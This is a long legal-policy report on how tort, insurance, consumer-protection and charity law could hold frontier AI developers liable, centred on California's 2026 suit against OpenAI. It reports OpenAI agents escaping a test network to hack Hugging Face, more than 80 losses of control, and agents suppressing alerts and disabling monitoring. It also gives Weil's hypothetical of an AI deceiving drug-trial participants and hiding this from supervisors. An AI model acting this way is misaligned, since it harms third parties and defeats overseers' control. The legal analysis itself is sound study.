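| The activity is uncommon | Few companies train frontier models, but huge numbers of people use them |
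| The place is unsuitable | Little bearing on software |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Hard for the plaintiff, because AI has many valuable uses |

The newer Restatement (Third) has only two requirements for strict liability. The activity must be uncommon, and it must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes care. This version helps plaintiffs, since a developer can no longer defend itself by pointing to the benefits of AI.

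The factor about reasonable care could decide many AI cases. In 1990 Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the maker of a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. He reasoned that careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. A developer could make the same argument about agents that escape from a badly built test network. The argument fails if the model deceived its developer in a way that no known method could detect, which is the kind of failure that worries people most about future systems.

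Mark Geistfeld, a New York University professor, objects to strict liability for AI because of its cost. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that many victims already have health insurance, so if developers must insure the same injuries, customers pay twice through higher prices. Customers then lose out unless the gain in safety is worth more than the extra insurance costs. His view may influence courts, because he is the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, and the institute also writes the Restatements. His argument is persuasive for everyday injuries. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, where the possible safety gain is far larger and health insurance would not cover most of the loss.

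### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines AI systems and other software as products, a classification that OpenAI disputes in Florida. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

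The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a company ignores a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. If a defective product and a hacker both contributed to the damage, the hacker's part does not reduce what the company owes the victim. Unlike the old directive, the new one does not let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical items.

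Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face and the businesses in the payment-network example therefore could not claim. A developer can defend itself by showing that it never put the model on the market. In most cases it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence is promising for a company whose model turns out to have an ability that no one knew how to test for.

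A second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business that suffers a loss must therefore rely on national law, which differs between member states.

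### Why damages do not deter the worst outcomes

Even the richest developers are judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages) if a disaster is large enough. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, which would cover about 13% of a $1 trillion loss. Suppose a precaution would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a loss. The precaution would be worth $1 billion to society, but it would reduce the expected damages of a company with $131 billion by only $131 million. If the precaution costs $500 million, the company has a financial reason to refuse it.

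Shareholders would also lose the value of their shares, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's value was expected to exceed $1 trillion. Fear of ruin therefore deters a company more than the cash figure suggests. But a company that would be ruined by a $2 trillion loss would lose no more from a $20 trillion one, and a start-up with little to lose may take risks that a rich company would not.

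In the very worst cases, nobody could sue, because the victims would be dead or the survivors would have no courts left. Weil calls such losses practically non-compensable, along with losses too large to pay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after a large enough AI catastrophe, so Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants courts to charge for the risk in smaller cases that reveal it. They would do this through punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish and deter. In Weil's hypothetical example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected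 loss of $2 billion. Each of the 100 participants therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages.

In a simpler example of how the deterrent is supposed to work, a developer's conduct has a 1% chance of causing an accident that it can pay for and a 0.001% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss that can't be compensated.

- The expected uncompensable loss is 0.00001 × $1 trillion = $10 million.
- The smaller accident happens once in 100 times, so the award in that case must be 100 times as large, or $1 billion.
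- Before acting, the developer expects to pay 1% × $1 billion = $10 million, which equals the risk it creates.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award and N is the expected uncompensable harm, here $10 million. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the conduct. If the accident would do $50 million of harm to a single plaintiff, CP is $50 million and CT is 1% of that, or $500,000. CP ÷ CT is then 100, so the award is 100 times $10 million, or $1 billion, as above.

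But Weil also writes that estimating CT depends on how much harm the system "has actually done". On that reading, CT is $50 million, the ratio is 1 and the award is only $10 million. The developer would expect to pay $100,000 for a $10 million risk. His drug trial example has the same problem, because it charges the whole $2 billion in one case regardless of how likely that case was. If the chance of the trial going wrong was 10%, the award should have been $20 billion. The two readings agree only when some compensable harm is nearly certain, for example when a model causes a steady stream of small accidents.

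The last part of the formula measures how much preventing the small harm would also prevent the large one. EP is the percentage fall in catastrophic risk for each 1% fall in the plaintiff's risk, and EA is the average across plaintiffs. If precautions that halve the risk of deception also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. A victim in the first case receives five times as much as a victim in the second with the same injuries. Without this adjustment, a developer could escape the awards by eliminating small, visible accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged.

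### How wrong the award could be

The size of the award depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure well.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Estimated chance of the smaller accident | Punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1% | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | 1% | $10 billion |
| 0.0001% | 1% | $100 million |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| 0.0001% | 10% | $10 million |

If each estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the award can be anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion. Weil accepts that juries will be imprecise, but he told AXRP that this does little harm if they are not biased in one direction, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. But errors that look balanced may not average out. If half of all juries put the chance of catastrophe ten times too high and half put it ten times too low, the awards are $10 billion and $100 million. Their average is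 $5.05 billion, about five times the correct amount of $1 billion.

Weil suggests that specialists help juries by testing models. For each route to catastrophe, separate tests would estimate whether the model could follow it and whether it would choose to. Adding up the results gives a minimum for N, since the testers will not have thought of every route. He wants the estimate to reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it acted. Jurors may find it hard to set hindsight aside after two weeks of evidence about an AI system that lied to its supervisors. Weil also points out that a regulator deciding how strict to be needs a similar estimate and has to make it earlier, with less information.

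Existing law is a bigger barrier. Courts award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct, which most AI accidents will not involve. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would seldom satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The invented example has a ratio of 20 to 1, and Weil's drug trial has 200 to 1. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) helps Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But the plaintiff would have suffered that damage. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe that could have happened would be outside it.

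A legislature could remove the requirement of malice, though not the constitutional limit. A clear statute would also give developers the warning they could otherwise say they lacked. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, partly because a court cannot announce a rule before a case arrives, and a developer that does not expect the rule will not act on it.

### What Weil concedes, and what happens to open models

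Weil admits that his remedy fails if small accidents seldom come before large ones, because a developer that expects no small accidents won't expect damages awards for them. He sees no strong reason to think AI accidents will follow this pattern, but a model that hid its intentions until it could do serious damage would fit it. The breakouts of 2026 suggest that some failures appear early, though they are little evidence about the failures that stayed hidden.

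Tort law also works less well across national borders. A company could move to a country that does not enforce American judgments, and Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to enforce each other's. If a government takes over the development of AI, private lawsuits become much less effective. A private company may also be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers, however much it would owe if they got in, so Weil accepts that some security rules may be necessary.

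People disagree more sharply about how strict liability would affect open models. It would fall hardest on developers that publish their weights, because they earn little or nothing from the people who download them, cannot monitor what those people do, and cannot recall a model after an accident. Universities would probably have to stop publishing powerful models, and researchers and small companies would lose the use of them.

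Weil would reply that a risk nobody can undo is still real, and that whoever creates it should take it into account. Developers of weak models would have little to fear from liability because they add little risk. But he concedes that liability would miss some harms. Meta might be liable if terrorists adapted one of its published models to build a weapon. But if Chinese laboratories learned from the model and OpenAI then cut corners to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay for a resulting accident. Weil concludes that open release may need direct regulation.

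He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. One of their worries is that some developers are too confident to be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. He would make them buy insurance. A developer could release a powerful model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover the model at an affordable price, or investors to put up enough money to cover it themselves. The more dangerous the model's abilities, the more cover it would need.

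### The nuclear precedent

Congress has required one industry to insure against disaster since 1957. The Price-Anderson Act combines compulsory insurance, a shared fund and a limit on liability:

1. The operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors.
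3. These payments come to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that sum the industry owes nothing further, and Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims.

After a sufficiently serious accident, nuclear operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The Supreme Court upheld the limit on liability in 1978. The system's one large American test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Nobody knows how well it would work after an accident that caused $100 billion of damage.

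The second layer gives each nuclear operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, the industry founded an institute to inspect reactors. The industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, has used the institute's ratings in setting premiums. AI developers could make a similar arrangement. If seven developers each bought $2 billion of insurance and promised up to $10 billion more after any member's disaster, victims could collect up to $72 billion, with $2 billion coming from the responsible developer's insurance and the rest from the seven promises. Each developer would want to see the others' test results because it could owe $10 billion for another's disaster.

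Weil opposes a similar cap on AI developers' liability. He argues that the government could cap what reactor operators owed and rely on safety rules because engineers know how to make reactors safe. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the largest losses. A legislature could avoid his objection by adopting the compulsory insurance and the shared fund without the cap. The nuclear industry asked for the cap because investors would not build reactors without one, but AI companies have had no such difficulty raising money.

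Public money is also harder to justify for AI. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that governments help to insure vaccines and nuclear power partly because the public benefits from immunity and energy. The case for taxpayers helping to insure a private chatbot company is less obvious. Tran adds that a national fund does little for victims in other countries, and the international fund she outlines depends on cooperation between states that are competing with each other.

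### When insurers make an industry safer

Insurance can also increase harm, because a company that has passed a risk to an insurer has less reason to reduce it. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more, making customers bear part of each loss and refusing to cover the worst risks. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and that they have the most room to do so in industries where companies were already too careless. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from compulsory insurance but did not fund the study.

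Trout thinks frontier AI meets the condition about carelessness for several reasons. Developers may be unable to pay for a disaster, and they are racing for customers. Safety research costs a company money immediately and later helps its rivals. Founders of young companies also tend to be optimistic. The market already penalizes companies whose chatbots give customers bad answers, so insurance would help most with accidents that hurt people other than customers.

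It is less certain that insurers would do the job well. Critics cite markets in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or settled for superficial compliance checks. Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and only the few largest developers, preferably through a single specialised mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. A single insurer would not have to compete on price, and it could recover the cost of safety research from all its members. He would forbid developers from using a "pure captive", an insurer owned by one developer, because it would have no reason to be strict with its owner. Developers would still control the mutual through their votes, so its independence would depend on their distrust of one another.

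### What insurers will cover now

Insurers are moving away from covering AI risks in ordinary business policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. One version excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI.

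By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to a count in Bloomberg Law. A filing only allows an insurer to use the exclusion, and many may not have done so. Most policies still don't mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover falls under these policies, Hindustan Times reports.

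Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a flaw in one widely used model could hurt thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of insurance. Brokers, who make money by arranging cover, still dislike the exclusions. John Doyle, who runs Marsh, the largest broker, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). His colleague Nick Studer told insurers in a letter that Marsh would advise clients to go elsewhere.

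Exclusions may push some of the risk back to developers, as business customers ask them to promise to pay for damage. They also leave victims without compensation if the company that used the AI is too small to pay. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers' refusals could also frighten directors into fixing safety problems. If a company reported a problem internally under the White House accord, its insurer might in some circumstances deny the directors cover. But this could equally persuade staff not to write the problem down.

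Policies written specifically for AI offer limited cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems the customer cannot explain, which on a strict reading might exclude every frontier model. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident.

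If a legislature required developers to buy $10 billion of liability cover tomorrow, they could not find it. That is roughly the size of the largest liability policy that Weil knew of in 2024. Weil proposes letting developers set aside their own money instead. Anthropic could do this out of its $131 billion, but a start-up would not have enough money. No outside insurer would inspect the models of developers that covered themselves this way.

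## Suits by public authorities for court orders and penalties

A private lawsuit usually ends in a payment, but a public authority can also ask a judge to order a company to change how it works. California Attorney General Rob Bonta asked for such an order when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit; OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls; and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later.

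### The break-in, and what OpenAI admits

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test and entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to the state, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

OpenAI does not dispute the break-in. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Much of the rest of the state's case is still allegation.

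| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI told it so |
| Agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems | Alleged |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped | Alleged |
| OpenAI stonewalled the investigation and discouraged staff from raising safety concerns | Alleged; OpenAI denies stonewalling |

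In the 2026 press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, California Attorney General Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that engineers caught before it left the test network might count as a loss of control.

Myrow reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. The state disagrees and cites the June breach of the Australian health portal. The state also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 cases, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many were serious.

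### The claim of unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are fraudulent, unfair or unlawful. The state can win by proving any one of these.

To prove fraud in this sense, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to prove that anyone relied on them or that OpenAI meant to lie. Fraud is probably the state's best argument, because the state can compare OpenAI's written assurances with records of what staff did. OpenAI may argue that general claims about taking safety seriously are too vague to deceive anyone, and courts often accept that defence. An assurance of constant oversight is more specific, and it was false if nobody was watching the agents.

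California courts have used more than one test of unfairness. Under one, they weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Under another, they ask whether the practice violates a policy the legislature has declared. SB 53 could supply such a policy even if its reporting rules do not cover the break-in.

To prove an unlawful practice, the state could rely on SB 53 or on the law against unauthorised access to computers. The latter requires a guilty state of mind, which is hard to show here.

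### Small penalties, and profits that are hard to trace

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that two defendants each committed one violation for each of the 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000, which is too small to concern OpenAI.

Penalties for misleading statements could be far larger, because courts may count each time a company communicated them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 communications. Because OpenAI has an enormous audience, the size of a penalty against it depends heavily on which statements the court finds misleading and how it counts them.

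The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property that it acquired through unfair competition and to give up the resulting profits, a remedy called disgorgement. Tests do not earn money directly, so the state would have to show, for example, that neglecting its monitoring saved OpenAI money or let it release a product sooner.

### The claim of public nuisance

Under California law, a nuisance includes anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. The interference is unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

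OpenAI could argue that the break-in violated no public right because it harmed only one private company. The state would reply that OpenAI's tests threaten every computer connected to the internet. A court can order someone to stop creating a nuisance before the harm occurs, but only if the threat is real, so the state's evidence of other intrusions is very important.

The parties will also dispute the social value of the tests. Developers test hacking ability to learn whether a model is dangerous, so OpenAI could argue that a strict order would leave it knowing less about its own models. But Bonta's argument is about unsafe testing, and a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus also has to contain it.

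### Lead paint and opioids

The best precedent for the state is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which ten Californian cities and counties sued companies that had sold lead paint decades earlier. An appeals court held that the companies had created a public nuisance by promoting the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The court rejected the companies' argument that paint inside private houses did not affect a public right, comparing housing to water and electricity as a resource that a community needs. Bonta can likewise compare computer networks to water and electricity.

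Under *ConAgra*, what the defendant knew also matters. Selling the paint was not enough for liability. The court ordered a new calculation of the clean-up costs because it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use after 1950. Bonta therefore emphasises what OpenAI knew. He alleges that the company had warned about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models were dangerous and broke its own internal policies.

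The best-known precedent against him comes from another state, Oklahoma. In 2019 a judge there ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards ending the opioid crisis, ruling that its marketing of painkillers was a public nuisance. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed this by five votes to one in 2021. The majority held that nuisance law did not suit claims about lawful products, because a manufacturer usually violates no public right, cannot control a product after selling it, and could remain liable forever. It also thought the legislature should set policy on the opioid crisis.

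The Oklahoma court's objection about control does not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone. They were part of its own test, and it was better placed than anyone else to stop them. The objection that judges should not make policy is more serious, but a trial judge in San Francisco must normally follow *ConAgra* and does not have to follow a decision from Oklahoma.

Oklahoma's reasoning is a bigger threat to suits over publicly released chatbots. Florida's complaint of 1 June 2026 against OpenAI makes ten claims, including two for product liability and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Florida is suing over ChatGPT's effects on its users, so OpenAI can argue that the case is about a product and that nuisance law does not apply.

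### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out is a weak defence in court, just as a speeding driver cannot escape a fine by pointing to other drivers. The complaint has more force as a policy argument, because an order against one company does not bind the others. Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

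OpenAI also says that it has strengthened its safeguards, published independent reports and told affected organisations about the incidents. This could matter more in court, because an injunction is meant to prevent future wrongs and a judge may refuse one if the company has already fixed the problem. According to the Associated Press, Bonta responds by citing OpenAI's own later findings. He says that OpenAI discovered in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and reported a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise.

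His use of those findings could discourage companies from publishing frank reports. The Unfair Competition Law gives courts some freedom to reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for lower penalties.

### What the suit could achieve before a judgment

The *ConAgra* suit began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when three companies agreed to pay $305 million. AI models could become very different in far less time. The state could ask for a preliminary injunction while the suit continues. In California, if a statute specifically allows an injunction and a public authority shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

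The suit may also produce information through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. The state can obtain internal messages and test logs and question engineers under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could give a fuller account of what happened. Bonta had already served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, but in a lawsuit a judge can deal with incomplete answers as they come up. Much of the evidence may stay confidential, because OpenAI will say that it contains trade secrets or would help attackers.

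A settlement could bring changes sooner. In August 2026 Bonta and a coalition of attorneys general announced a $17 billion settlement with Meta over social media's effects on children. An independent auditor will oversee compliance. OpenAI could similarly agree to let an outside monitor check its test networks and report to the state. If a judge approves the settlement as a court order, breaking it can be contempt of court. But Myrow points out that the public learns less if the parties settle before trial, so the state would have to insist on publication as a term.

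Myrow thinks an order against OpenAI could influence its rivals, much as lawsuits against some medical-device firms affected their competitors. California has an advantage in the case because OpenAI is based there, but it also has a reason to be lenient because the industry has become important to its budget. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

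### Computer crime without a criminal

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Its central offences require intentional access to a computer without authorization, and California's hacking statute requires the person to act knowingly. An AI agent is not a person who can commit a crime, and nobody has shown that any OpenAI employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

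The law already covers some accidental damage. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many more computers than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to get into other people's computers, even though he had not meant to damage them. OpenAI's case is different because it meant its agents to stay inside a test.

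A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job, but an employee must normally have had the required intent. The difference between "ignored" and "missed" in Bonta's allegation therefore matters. If an engineer saw the agents inside another company's servers and let them carry on, a prosecutor could argue that the access had become intentional, but that argument fails if nobody looked at the logs.

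The intent requirement therefore gives careless companies some protection. Courts limit this protection by treating people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. But this rule does not cover a company that was merely too busy to check.

A legislature could fill the gap by making it an offence to run AI agents recklessly if the agents then break into someone's computer. The drafter would have to protect security researchers who have permission to attack a system but slightly exceed that permission.

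Until then, civil claims are a better fit because nuisance law and the bans on unfair and deceptive practices let the state focus on what OpenAI did and what it told the public, without having to find a person who intended the attack.

### Why private citizens can seldom sue to prevent a catastrophe

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he wanted a court to keep the company's products out of the state. He claimed public nuisance, as Bonta did 18 months later, along with product liability, negligent design and breach of the public trust doctrine. He asked for an injunction until OpenAI could show it had adopted comprehensive safety measures.

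The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* on 17 September 2025 because Hunt did not have standing. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete and personal injury that is present or imminent and was caused by the defendant. The judge emphasised words in Hunt's complaint such as "could", "may" and "potential". Hunt had described what might happen to Hawaii, but had not shown that it would affect him differently from other residents. His expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake.

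The judge also found that the injunction would not solve the problem Hunt described, because other companies could keep offering similar AI systems in Hawaii. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though new rules would only have slowed global warming. But Congress had authorised that kind of challenge, and no statute gave Hunt a similar right.

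The court allowed Hunt to refile every claim except the one based on public trust, a doctrine that in Hawaii binds the state government and not private companies. He filed a new complaint and asked for another injunction (Law360, *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI again replied that he described only possible future harms (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). No ruling in his favour has been widely reported.

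The Hawaii ruling quotes a California case, *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which the judge told plaintiffs worried about AI's risks to humanity that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that advocacy groups have since sued AI companies to make them freeze their models. To sue in federal court, such a group generally has to show that the threatened harm is imminent for itself or at least one of its members.

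The standing requirement works badly for catastrophic risk, because everyone faces the same danger and a concrete injury may not occur until the catastrophe does. The requirement still makes some sense, since without it anyone who disliked a technology could ask a judge to ban it.

Bonta does not face this obstacle. Federal standing rules do not bind state courts, and California's statutes expressly allow its attorney general to bring both of his claims. A private person in California, by contrast, can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury from it, and under the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property. Bonta's request is also narrower than Hunt's. He wants to change how OpenAI tests its own agents, and a court order requiring that could work even if OpenAI's rivals changed nothing.

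### Other public action against AI developers

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within weeks of the break-in. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) describes a letter, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, directing the company to keep everything related to the intrusion. Such a letter doesn't start a lawsuit, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving the letter risks severe penalties if a suit follows. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) accuses OpenAI of operating an experimental model without adequate safeguards.

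At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT itself when Bonta filed his suit. They allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or others. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, and has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Those suits could lead OpenAI to change how ChatGPT responds to users, but they have little to do with agents escaping from a test.

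The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so it negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order. A similar order could bind several developers at once, which California's suit cannot do.

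New York is relying more on permanent staff. Its RAISE Act creates an office for frontier developers within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Officials who read developers' safety documents every year may notice a weakness before an accident, whereas in Bonta's case the state began its formal investigation about two months after the break-in. New York's attorney general can sue developers that break the act for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

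### Whether judges should set safety practice

A judge will probably decide the unfair competition claim, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury in such cases. If Bonta wins, the judge will have to turn "adequate safeguards" into instructions that an engineer can follow. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. An order that said only this would be too vague to enforce, so the judge might also forbid connections from a test network to the internet without an employee's approval, require someone to answer every alert within 15 minutes, and make OpenAI report each escape to the state within two days.

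Judges know little about AI agents, and they hear mainly from the two sides in a case. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked federal judges to limit power companies' carbon emissions under nuisance law. The Supreme Court refused, partly because an expert agency was better equipped to set limits than judges issuing orders case by case. But Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency that job. No federal agency can set testing rules for frontier models, so if judges refuse to act, AI companies will keep setting their own rules.

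Judges can also get help by appointing neutral experts or a monitor who reports to the court. They can change an injunction when the technology changes. In 2006 a federal judge put medical care in California's prisons under a court-appointed manager because prisoners were dying needlessly. Care improved, but the court was still involved two decades later.

Courts routinely decide questions like whether OpenAI broke its own rules or left agents unwatched on a badly sealed network. A judge would find it much harder to decide whether a model is too dangerous to train, and Bonta has apparently not asked for that. However, an order based only on a company's own rules would require the least of the companies with the weakest rules. In September, 25 attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to put federal regulators in charge of safety testing and to give government investigators direct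 access to companies' records after an incident.

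## Charity law, company law and investor disclosure

A court order like the one Bonta wants would come from outside OpenAI. Company law determines who can overrule a developer's managers from inside, and the rules depend on the developer's legal form. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Directors who block a profitable product for safety reasons must usually be able to justify the decision as good for shareholders in the long run. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its stated purpose, and a public official can take them to court if they don't.

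### A charity for all of humanity

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes OpenAI's founding certificate, which promised technology that would "benefit the public" and declared the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and research into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control.

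The people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue to enforce its purpose, so the state's attorney general enforces it on their behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority because he supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

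### The donor who sued

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control over its business. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a rival, xAI, was already suing OpenAI. He had given it $38 million, or about $44 million by other accounts, and he argued that it was breaking the charitable promise that had led him to donate. He asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction against the restructuring.

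The judge refused in March 2025. A donor normally has no more right than anyone else to enforce a charity's purpose, so Musk had to show that his gift had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted the money on condition that it stayed a nonprofit. He had no written gift agreement, and OpenAI had published emails suggesting that he supported a for-profit plan. The judge called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up".

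But Lovely reports in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that she also indicated an injunction would be fair if a trust existed, and that she repeatedly noted the attorneys general could sue without having to prove one. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Lovely that a nonprofit may change its purpose only when the old one is defunct. The March of Dimes, for example, moved on to other causes after vaccines had largely eliminated polio, but the goal of making AI safe is clearly not defunct. Dorff added that directors who put their own interests first could be personally liable for what the charity lost.

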